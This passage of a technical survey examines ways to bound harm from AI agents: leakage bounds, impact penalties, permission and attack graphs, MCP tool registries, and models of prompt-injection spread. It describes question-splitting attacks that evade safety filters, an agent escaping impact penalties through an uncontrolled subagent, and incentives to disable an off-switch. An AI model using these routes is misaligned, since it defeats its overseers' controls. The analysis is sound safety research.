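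The company's bound no longer holds if another team publishes exact figures from the same tickets. The bound also limits only what readers learn about one customer, not how they act on it.

### Many harmless answers

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to bound what people can infer from a language model's answers. They were worried that someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and combine the answers to get information the model would refuse to give.

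They tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model played the attacker and questioned a larger one, with a filter screening both the questions and the answers. The researchers compared the attacker's confidence in the correct choice before and after, and measured the leak as:

p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The first factor gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker confident. A ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2.0, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.02.

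With one attacking model, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard method of tricking a model into answering directly. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 of the roughly six interactions per attack, compared with 1.15 for the direct method. Splitting also leaked more in the other three comparisons, though the difference for chemistry with the same attacking model could easily be chance.

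Suppose a system guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the question. Glukhov and colleagues proved that the leak over k answers is then at most:

kε + a term for dependence between the answers

The second term can be large. Suppose the secret is a single yes or no. One answer gives the result of a coin toss, and another gives the same result if the secret is yes and the opposite if it is no. Each answer alone reveals nothing, so kε is zero, but together they reveal the secret. Glukhov and colleagues' dependence term covers this case, and the company would have to know its size before it could state a limit.

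Glukhov and colleagues also describe a system that meets the per-answer limit, ε, by sometimes returning an empty reply. It returns the real answer with probability ε divided by the worst leak any answer could cause. Suppose that worst leak is 0.5 and the company wants a total leak of at most 1 over 100 answers, with no dependence between them. Each answer may leak 0.01, so the system gives a real reply 2% of the time, even to honest users. They also proved that every system with such a guarantee loses some usefulness.

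This is much harder to apply than differential privacy. A publisher can calculate how much one customer changes a count, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the most that any language model answer could reveal to any attacker. The company might not know k either, since one person can use several accounts or ask another company's model.

Later research has put more effort into detection. In 2025, Davis Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for defences that look for harmful patterns across many requests instead of judging each separately. Such defences may make the attack harder, but measuring how often they succeed gives an estimate rather than a proven bound. An attacker who spreads questions across providers may also leave no pattern that any single provider can detect.

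### Penalising an agent's effect on the world

Other researchers have tried to limit everything an agent changes. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, and subtracts a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total as:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

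Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many possible states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 otherwise.

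Consider a grid with two squares and two vases. The agent can stand on either square and each vase can be whole or broken, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The agent can always move but can't mend a vase. If the baseline is the state with both vases whole, the penalties are:

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the baseline state |
|---|---|---|---|
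| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 |

A simpler penalty, in the last column, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the second. Relative reachability also penalises breaking the second vase, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so a tenth would add less than 0.001. For an agent that does many small kinds of damage, relative reachability would badly understate the total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, which might help.

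The agent's behaviour also depends on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it may undo its own work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

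Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. The penalty for action a in state s is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s if it pursued extra goal i, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's total reward is the task reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale, where Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. Penalty counts gains in the Qᵢ values as well as losses, so the method also discourages the agent from acquiring power.

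Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid-worlds. The full version, which could predict the results of its actions, passed all five, and relative reachability with a different baseline passed three. A simpler version behaved well with as few as five randomly chosen extra goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, Turner's thesis, reports similar caution in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules.

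Delayed effects are harder to penalise correctly. In one of the five tests, a robot must disable its off-switch within two steps or shut down. With the extra goal of staying on and the usual discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the robot can still disable it on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch makes the difference between 250 and nothing. The full version solves this case by comparing predictions several steps ahead, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it misses anything that happens after the last step it checks. It could therefore miss the harm from a library that does no damage for months.

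These penalties also don't set a bound on harm. A large enough task reward can outweigh any penalty, which is partly deliberate, since a cooking agent has to break eggs. Two later proposals deal with the weighting:

- Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact above the task, so that no amount of task reward can buy a larger impact.
- *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

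Limiting the rate of bad outcomes does bound their number, but a 1% limit still allows 100 in 10,000 actions, and one of those could be the library that goes to 200 customers.

### Acting through a second agent

Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent could avoid such penalties by building another agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot has to press a blue button. The penalty applies if the robot becomes better able to press a red button than if it had done nothing. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. If each move multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, its ability to press the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

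The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves and passes beside the red one. The robot's ability there would be 0.9, incurring a penalty of about 0.47. A detour avoids the penalty but takes 28 moves, so the robot builds a second robot and sends it along the short route. When the second robot is beside the red button, the first is still 8 moves away, so its ability is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

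This works only if the second robot doesn't take orders from the first. If it would press the red button on request, the first robot's ability would rise to 0.9. The penalty therefore gives the first robot a reason to build a machine it can't control.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment makes the loophole larger. The first robot programs the second to wait for two turns and then do whatever suits the task. During those turns the first robot could reach the red button as before, so it gets no penalty for building the second. Afterwards the first robot does nothing, and an agent that does nothing never gets a penalty.

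One repair would be to count the second robot's abilities too. Armstrong replied that this requires a definition of an agent. The first robot could push a boulder down the same corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it wanted to press the red button.

Another repair compares the world with one in which the first robot did nothing from the start. The second robot then can't press the red button, because approaching it would make it easier for the first robot to get the button pressed. But the second robot can still stand beside the button, able to press it. Armstrong concluded that under this baseline the trick mostly defeats attainable utility preservation but doesn't defeat relative reachability, because damage by the second robot still reduces the states the first can reach.

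In the comments on the post, one reader argued that robust measures would have to use details of the environment, much as people use a complex set of rules to decide who is responsible for a child who breaks a vase. Turner replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. The Game of Life results support the first claim, but they don't show what happens when an agent can build another agent. Another proposal is to measure the agent's ability at its own task instead of at unrelated goals. This makes it harder to hide a gain in power, but an agent could break a vase without penalty if the vase had nothing to do with its task.

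Armstrong's objection seems to hold against penalties that measure only the first agent's abilities. The company's support agent wouldn't need to build anything, since the coding agent already exists and acts on its tickets. Filing one more ticket might barely change what the support agent could achieve at other goals, so the penalty could miss most of the effect.

### Limiting the routes an agent has reason to use

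Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an agent's reason for using a harmful route. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs might be an example. The designer draws a causal graph, with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects and on to the reward, and then trains the agent as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part:

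score for action a = reward if the agent does a, but the delicate part develops as it would under a default action

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Their method scores every action as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

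A similar rule could apply to the support agent. Suppose the company rewards it for reducing the number of tickets. The agent could do this by fixing problems or by giving such unhelpful answers that customers stop writing. The company could treat customers' willingness to write as delicate and calculate the reward as if that willingness had stayed normal, so that discouraging customers would not increase the reward.

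The agent might still discourage them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated an article recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and tastes changed somewhat even when recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended side effects, and they know of no general way to prove that it can.

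The method also requires a lot of causal knowledge. The designer must know which parts of the world affect which others, be able to observe them at least partly, and decide which are delicate. They must also estimate how the delicate part would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect along a chosen route, however much data they produce. The designer can fill this gap with a simulator or further assumptions.

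Farquhar and colleagues suggest filling in the delicate part by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how that part normally changes, or holding it at its present value. The company has no simulator of its 200 customers. It could assume they will write as often next month as they did this month, but a holiday or a new competitor would make that assumption wrong.

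## Maps of permissions and dependencies

A causal graph like Farquhar and colleagues' would require the company to know how its customers respond to the agent. Security analysts usually draw a simpler graph, with a point for each party or resource and an arrow wherever one can affect another. They follow the arrows to see how far a fault could spread, without having to estimate how likely each step is.

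In the invented company, the arrows come from what each party can read, write, approve or trigger:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who writes in | Support agent | The agent reads the message |
| Support agent | Coding agent | One writes to the ticket queue and the other reads it |
| Coding agent | Engineer | The engineer reads each proposal |
| Engineer | Build server | Approval triggers publication |
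| Build server | 200 customers | Publication triggers installation |

A program can then find everything a party can reach. It starts with that party, adds everything one arrow away, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Starting from a stranger who writes in, it reaches the 200 customers in the fifth round. Every route on the map to the customers passes through the engineer, so the engineer's approval is a good place for extra checks.

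### Attack graphs

Many real steps need several things at once, as when an intruder needs both a password and a connection to the right machine. Attack graphs handle such combinations. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with an intruder achieving a goal.

Red teams, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them, used to draw these graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues considered this impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), they instead used model checking, in which software searches a system's possible states for ones that break a stated rule. If the rule is that no stranger can change the library, each violation the software finds is an attack.

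The number of possible states doubles with each kind of access an intruder could hold, so 30 kinds give 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. In the same year, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik made the problem tractable by assuming that an intruder never loses access once gained. The program then needs to track only one growing set of access. Each kind can be added only once, so the calculation ends after at most 30 additions.

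This assumption usually errs on the side of caution. Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule, for example, an agent loses permissions when it reads an outsider's document. A map that ignores the loss will show some routes that the system would block, but it won't leave out any that the system would allow.

The exception is a loss that opens a route, such as the reduction in the company's ticket checkers. An analyst who records only gains has to enter "nobody checks this ticket" as a gain, or the route will be missing from the map.

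The rules for drawing arrows also limit what an attack graph can show. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extended MulVAL, a tool that builds attack graphs from logical rules, by adding rules for how a compromise spreads from a software supplier to its users. One test case was the attack on the phone-software company 3CX, which involved two supply chains in succession. Finding the attack paths required both the original rules and the new ones. A company that maps network access and software suppliers separately could likewise miss paths that depend on both.

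### Measuring how far influence extends

Parisel's influence graph applies this approach to agents and adds a measure of distance. The company first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between actions on two different resources is:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that reflects the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

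With F at 1.75, as for the most distant pairs in Parisel's example, the distances are:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One team in Finance | 3 | 0.0137 |
| Finance | 2 | 0.0547 |
| Operations, which includes Finance and Engineering | 1 | 0.21875 |
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, while F can at most double it. Two resources in different divisions therefore always count as further apart than a pair within one division, however sensitive that pair is.

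Parisel then decides whether one agent can influence another in three steps:

1. The two agents must "meet". Either the first can write to something that the second can read, or they can send each other messages. Parisel treats a message channel as working in both directions, because a reply can also carry a prompt injection.
2. If they meet through a shared resource, the influence potential is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they can exchange messages, all the actions of both agents count.
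3. If the potential is at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses, the graph gets an arrow from the first agent to the second.

An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows on the map. The agent's effective radius is the greatest distance between any two actions in that set, and the company can cap it.

Parisel gives an example with 10 agents and 18 resources. One agent can write to a feed of market rates and to a queue, both in Finance, so its direct radius is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.0547. A second agent can read that queue and a software signing key in Engineering. The distance from the rate feed to the signing key is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which equals the chosen θ, so the first agent gets an arrow to the second. This raises the first agent's effective radius to 0.21875, four times its direct radius, although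 its permissions haven't changed.

Parisel illustrates the method with invented agents, but has not tested it on a real company and leaves assessing the accuracy of its warnings to future work.

### Approvals that an agent can influence

Parisel also looks for pairs of agents that could get around a control together. The term for this is collusion, but the agents need not intend anything. Any of three conditions is enough:

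| Condition | Test | How it could arise in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | An agent can approve another's access and can also influence that agent | The support agent approves the coding agent's access to repositories and also writes its tickets |
| Decision manipulation | An agent can influence the agent that approves its access | The coding agent writes the explanation that a reviewing agent reads |
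| Cross-domain composition | One agent can influence another, and their effective autonomy covers two areas that policy keeps separate | An agent that handles public messages can influence one that runs payroll |

The second condition would flag a lot of ordinary work. An approver has to read the request, so whoever writes it has some influence over the approver. Almost any automated review between distant departments would meet this condition. Parisel's full standard allows no collusion cases, even if the company has explicitly permitted the influence. That seems too strict as a rule for deployment. A flag could still be a useful reason to look more closely, which is how Parisel intends companies to use it.

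The results also depend heavily on θ. Three of the four arrows in Parisel's example have a potential of exactly 0.21875. If the company set θ at 0.22 instead, without changing any agent's permissions, those three arrows and both collusion cases would disappear, and the first agent's effective radius would fall back to 0.0547.

A threshold above zero can also leave a serious route off the graph. Suppose the support agent can write only to the ticket queue, and a mailing agent reads only that queue but can email all 200 customers. The greatest distance between what the support agent writes and what the mailing agent reads is zero. The formula for a shared resource does not include what the mailing agent can write, so the graph has no arrow between them.

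Setting θ to zero fixes this, because every meeting then produces an arrow. Effective autonomy then includes every action of every agent reachable through the recorded meetings, but the graph is larger and flags more harmless pairs. With a higher threshold, the method is better suited to deciding what to review first than to setting a bound.

Even then, the radius measures how far apart resources are and is a poor measure of the harm an agent could do to any of them. Reading the shared module and deleting it both count as a distance of zero, so an agent that could already read the module would keep the same radius if it gained permission to delete it.

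The calculation takes little computing power. For 50 agents with 40 actions each, it needs at most 50 × 49 × 40², or about 3.9 million, comparisons. Keeping the inputs correct is likely to take far more work, since somebody has to maintain the tree, the sensitivity labels, and the lists of who can approve what and which areas must stay separate.

### Maps of software packages

Software packages are easier to map because each one lists the other packages it needs. Researchers have studied npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, most closely. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that using an average package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. According to Cyware's *The butterfly effect*, the study covered 5,386,239 package versions, 199,327 maintainers and 609 known security issues. Cyware also reports the study's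 finding that attackers could put malicious code into most npm packages by taking over a small number of maintainers' accounts.

In at least one prominent case, reach did not predict where attackers would strike. Adrian Colyer points out in his summary of *Small world with high risks* (2019) that event-stream, a package attackers compromised in 2018, would not have made the top 1,000 in a ranking of targets.

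In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) mapped the direct and indirect dependencies of 1,077,946 npm packages. They drew a random sample from a September 2023 list of 3.9 million packages, then removed those that were unavailable or unsuitable. Of the remaining packages, 61.3% depended on at least one other package, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network.

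Of the 1,515 vulnerabilities found, the seven most common accounted for 25% of cases and the top 23 for half. Fixing the most common ones first, and getting users to install the fixes, would therefore help far more than fixing them in any other order.

However, a map can show only reported flaws. On average, a fix arrived about four years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version, and public databases listed the flaw about 19 days after the fix. For most of that time, a map of known vulnerabilities would have shown nothing wrong with these packages.

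Public maps also tend to leave out use outside the package registry. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated how changes in the upkeep of Python packages affect the packages that depend on them, but did not cover use beyond the registry. In the invented company's case, such a map might include the library but would omit the 200 firms that install it.

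### Maps of agent tools

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as searching a database or sending a message. Studies of these servers have grown quickly. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites one of 1,899 servers and another of 8,060 servers and 341 client programs.

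In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 78,302 projects that appeared to be MCP servers. They also searched 16,165 code repositories that appeared to use such servers and found 9,200 configuration file entries that named a server. They matched 5,975 of these entries to a known project. The other 3,225 (35%) are connections with an unknown endpoint.

Some of the matches may also be wrong, and Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how many. Even a correct match shows only that a developer configured the server, because the data do not record whether any agent used it.

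*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that most such measurements also describe whole servers, and that individual tools have had less attention. This makes reach harder to estimate, because the same server may offer one tool that reads a record and another that deletes it.

These maps can also go out of date quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Among servers that had changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days.

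Many of these changes were probably harmless, because even a reworded description counts as a silent change. But 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, kept their names while moving a remote connection to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine. Neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify existing users when either happens.

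The registry also does not record individual tool definitions. If a server's "search tickets" tool gained the ability to close tickets, the registry entry could stay the same. The company could partly protect itself by recording the host and the exact package version it approved, then requiring a new review when either changed. This would not catch a code change on a remote server whose address stayed the same.

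Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses and checked a sample of the results by hand. After correction for false alarms, about 6.8% of servers appeared to accept connections without proper authentication. On a map, such a server may need an arrow from anyone who can connect to it. About 0.5% passed a caller's credential on to another service, which makes a confused deputy attack possible.

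The raw scan was much less reliable for some problems. Only 24% of the checked warnings about overly broad permissions were correct, so a map based on uncorrected results would greatly overstate the number of such permissions. The scan found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, but it could have missed disguised ones. Researchers have demonstrated that this kind of attack is possible.

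### Finding out what a tool does

Many of the arrows on a map come from descriptions that a tool's developer wrote. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give an example of how these can mislead. A tool's description promises only to write text to a file, but its code also reports the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. Adam and colleagues therefore work from the code:

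1. A program traces every path the tool's code could take and lists its possible effects, such as writing a file or using the network.
2. Before each call, the agent's software compares this list with a policy for the current task.
3. If an effect is acceptable only in some cases, the tool's developer adds a small sandbox, which checks the actual file name or network address just before the effect happens.
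4. The analysis program confirms that the developer has put sandboxes everywhere they are needed and that no other code can alter their settings.

The sandboxes are necessary because the code rarely fixes the file name in advance. The analysis has to treat any tool that can write to one file as able to write to every file, so without them it would block a lot of legitimate work.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on one real tool server, to which they had added some undisclosed reporting. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

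| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

One of the harmful versions was a combined effect. A user asked the agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, so publishing the project would have leaked the key. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku make this mistake. Each tool did what the user asked, and a list of each tool's effects would not reveal the leak, because the leak depends on the file's contents and the order of the calls. The prototype prevented the leak by changing the policy once the key was present.

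These results are promising, but the tests covered only six cases and assumed that somebody had supplied the right policy for each request. The prototype also works only for tools written in Rust, a language that makes this kind of analysis relatively easy. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use.

The analysis also cannot trace an effect once it enters another system, such as a database or a website. It could show that the support agent's ticket tool contacts the ticket system, but not that a coding agent reads the queue.

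### Routes nobody uses

A map shows what could happen, and much of that never will. Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov (2026), in *Propagation Model for SSC attacks*, separate four questions about a flaw in a software component. They use Log4j, a common logging component whose vulnerable versions could run an attacker's code after logging a specially written line of text:

1. Does the program include the component?
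2. Is it a vulnerable version?
3. Can the program ever run the vulnerable part?
4. Can text from an attacker get there?

Four open-source inventory tools, tested on three projects, could answer only the first two questions. This matters because most warnings at that level may be false. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found in a case study that 92.0% of the warnings from matching package versions were false positives. Tracing which functions a program calls removed many of them.

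But removing routes can also introduce errors. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) describes how calls from one package into another are difficult to trace, because programs can choose what to load while they run. An analyst who deletes every route without a visible call might delete one that works.

Deleting routes is even harder to justify with agents. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Harrison and colleagues proved a similar result for the access matrix.

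A map can list everything an agent is permitted to do without any prediction of what it will do, so Shi and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance seems too strong. The resulting bound may be far larger than any likely harm, but it still holds if the map includes routes the agent never takes.

### Routes nobody recorded

A route missing from the map makes the bound false, and credentials are a common cause of missing routes. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a case in which attackers obtained the credentials of a maintainer of eslint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, and published a malicious version that tried to steal its users' access tokens. An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can publish new versions of every package its owner can publish, including packages that don't depend on the one where the theft took place.

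Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-copying program that researchers identified in November 2025, spread through npm using stolen credentials. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the monitoring company Datadog, which counted 796 compromised packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. A dependency map could show who might install those packages, but not which other packages the attackers could publish with the stolen credentials.

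Components can also be missing from the records. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of research on software inventories, lists hidden packages and false positives among the main obstacles to using these inventories. An agent that runs under an employee's login may also have access that no list of agents shows.

Informal requests are harder still to record. A sales manager might phone the engineer and ask for a customer's fix to go out before the weekend. The engineer publishes it without the usual review, and the only written trace is an ordinary approval. To include this route on the map, an analyst would have to know that the manager can get the engineer to skip the review.

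On the invented company's map, every route from a ticket to the library passes through the engineer. If somebody has left the build server's publishing credential in a settings file in one of the 12 repositories, the coding agent can read it, and a malicious ticket could lead to a published library without any approval. The arrows on the map would all still be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that every route passes through the engineer.

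The company could search its repositories for credentials like this one. It could also compare its logs with the map and investigate any action that does not follow the arrows, though this would find only routes that somebody has already used.

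## Mathematical models of spread between agents

On the invented company's map, trouble passes from one kind of party to the next and stops at the customers, but agents of the same kind can also pass it to one another. Suppose the company gives each of its 300 employees an assistant that reads and writes shared documents. A hidden instruction in a document compromises one assistant, which copies the instruction into its next report, where a colleague's assistant reads it. A map would have arrows between nearly all the assistants, so it would show only that the instruction could reach all 300. Models of spread also include how often each step happens, which helps to show whether an outbreak is likely to grow or die out.

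### The reproduction number

The simplest model is the branching process, which grew out of Francis Galton's work on why family names die out. It starts with one compromised agent, and each compromised agent compromises a random number of others. The average of this number is the reproduction number, R.

The first agent compromises R others on average, those compromise R² between them, and so on. The expected total, T, is therefore 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. Each newly compromised agent starts an outbreak with the same expected size as the original, so:

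T = 1 + R × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R)

This holds only when R is below 1.

| R | Expected total, including the first agent |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite value |

A small error in R can therefore invalidate a limit on the total. If the company estimates R at 0.95 and could be wrong by 0.04 either way, the expected total is between 11 and 100. If the error could be as large as 0.05, the expected total may be infinite.

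Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Suppose the number of assistants that each compromised assistant goes on to compromise follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events. The company has observed 300 compromised assistants, but it would need about 1,500 to rule out a true value of 1 at the 95% level from an observed average of 0.95.

### Expected size and worst case

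Even an exact R gives only the average outbreak size, and individual outbreaks can be far from it. If R is 0.9 and the number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise follows a Poisson distribution, the average outbreak in the model compromises 10 agents. About 41% of outbreaks never get past the first assistant, while about 1.7% compromise more than 100 agents.

The model sets no upper limit on the size of an outbreak. The company's real maximum is 300, whatever the value of R, because it has only 300 assistants. If the company could prove that R was at most 0.9, the average outbreak would reach at most 10 assistants. The probability of an outbreak reaching all 300 would then be at most 1 in 30, however much outbreaks varied in size.

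Uneven spread makes R harder to measure. Suppose nine in ten compromised assistants compromise no others and the tenth compromises nine. R is still 0.9 and the expected total is still 10, but 90% of outbreaks end with the first assistant. If the company ran five separate trials, it would have a 59% chance of seeing no spread.

A large outbreak is not certain even when R is above 1. At an R of 1.1, again with a Poisson distribution, about 82% of outbreaks that start with one agent die out by chance.

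### Two kinds of agent

A single R can be misleading when a company runs different kinds of agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through an example with networked agents, which can write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents, which read some of what the networked ones produce. A reproduction matrix gives the average number of agents of each kind that one compromised agent goes on to compromise:

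| Compromised agent | Networked agents, baseline | Isolated agents, baseline | Networked agents, with controls | Isolated agents, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

All eight entries are illustrative, and none was measured in a real system. The controls include isolating messages, quarantining imported material and removing compromised agents sooner.

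The matrix's largest eigenvalue takes the place of R. It is the factor by which the outbreak grows in each round once the mix of the two kinds has settled. If a and d are the entries for spread within each kind, and b and c are the entries for spread between them, the largest eigenvalue is:

½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

With the controls, this gives ½ × [0.47 + √0.0849], or about 0.381, so outbreaks tend to die out. The expected total is about 1.7 agents if the first agent is networked and about 1.3 if it is isolated.

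The baseline gives about 1.092, although both entries for spread within a kind are well below 1. If the company tested each kind alone, it would calculate an expected total of 4 for the networked agents and about 1.8 for the isolated ones. These separate tests would miss the combined effect of the two kinds, which have no finite expected total together because a networked agent can compromise an isolated one that then compromises another networked one.

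When a and d are both below 1, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 if bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). In the baseline, bc is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.1375. Reducing spread from networked to isolated agents from 0.40 to anything below 0.25 would therefore bring the eigenvalue below 1. But the expected total could still be large. With that spread at 0.20, it would be about 27 for an outbreak that starts with a networked agent.

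The matrix covers only spread from one agent to another. When the company publishes a harmful library, 200 customers can install it on the same day even if R among the customers is zero, meaning that none of them passes it to another.

### Fitting a model to agents' conversations

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested whether a model of this kind could match real exchanges between agents. They tracked the probability, sᵢ, that agent i has adopted a particular false claim:

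sᵢ(next round) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)]

The product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such message leads the reader to adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops a claim it has adopted. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two others that both hold the claim, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is 1 − 0.63², or roughly 60%.

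Their first test used a meaningless random codeword, so that the agents' opinion of its truth could not affect the result. They gave it to one of five agents, let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials for each network shape, then searched for the β and δ that best matched the average curve.

They later fitted the same model to what they call real attack traces, which were logs from their own tests on six agent frameworks. In these tests, they injected false claims presented as company policy or urgent security fixes.

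| What spread | Network | β | δ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | Star, with one central agent | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.0008 |
| Codeword | One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Codeword | Chain with some two-way links | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0.0045 |
| Codeword | Every agent reads every other | 0.370 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| False claims | Star (CrewAI) | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.0471 |
| False claims | Star (LangGraph) | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.0310 |
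| False claims | Chain (LangChain) | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| False claims | Chain (MetaGPT) | 0.593 | 0.000 | 0.0468 |
| False claims | Shared conversation (AutoGen) | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.0274 |
| False claims | Shared conversation (CAMEL) | 0.270 | 0.010 | 0.0216 |

The codeword curves fit well, with typical errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points in the share of agents infected. For the attack logs, the mean squared error averages 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 points. That fit is good enough to describe the general shape of the spread but too rough to set a limit.

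Even the good fits are weaker evidence than they look, because Xie and colleagues chose two numbers to match four points on each codeword curve and did not test the result on separate trials. The numbers also transfer poorly. In star-shaped networks, β was 0.67 for a codeword but 0.22 and 0.47 for false claims in two frameworks. A company therefore could not use this table to get a rate for its own agents from their network shape alone.

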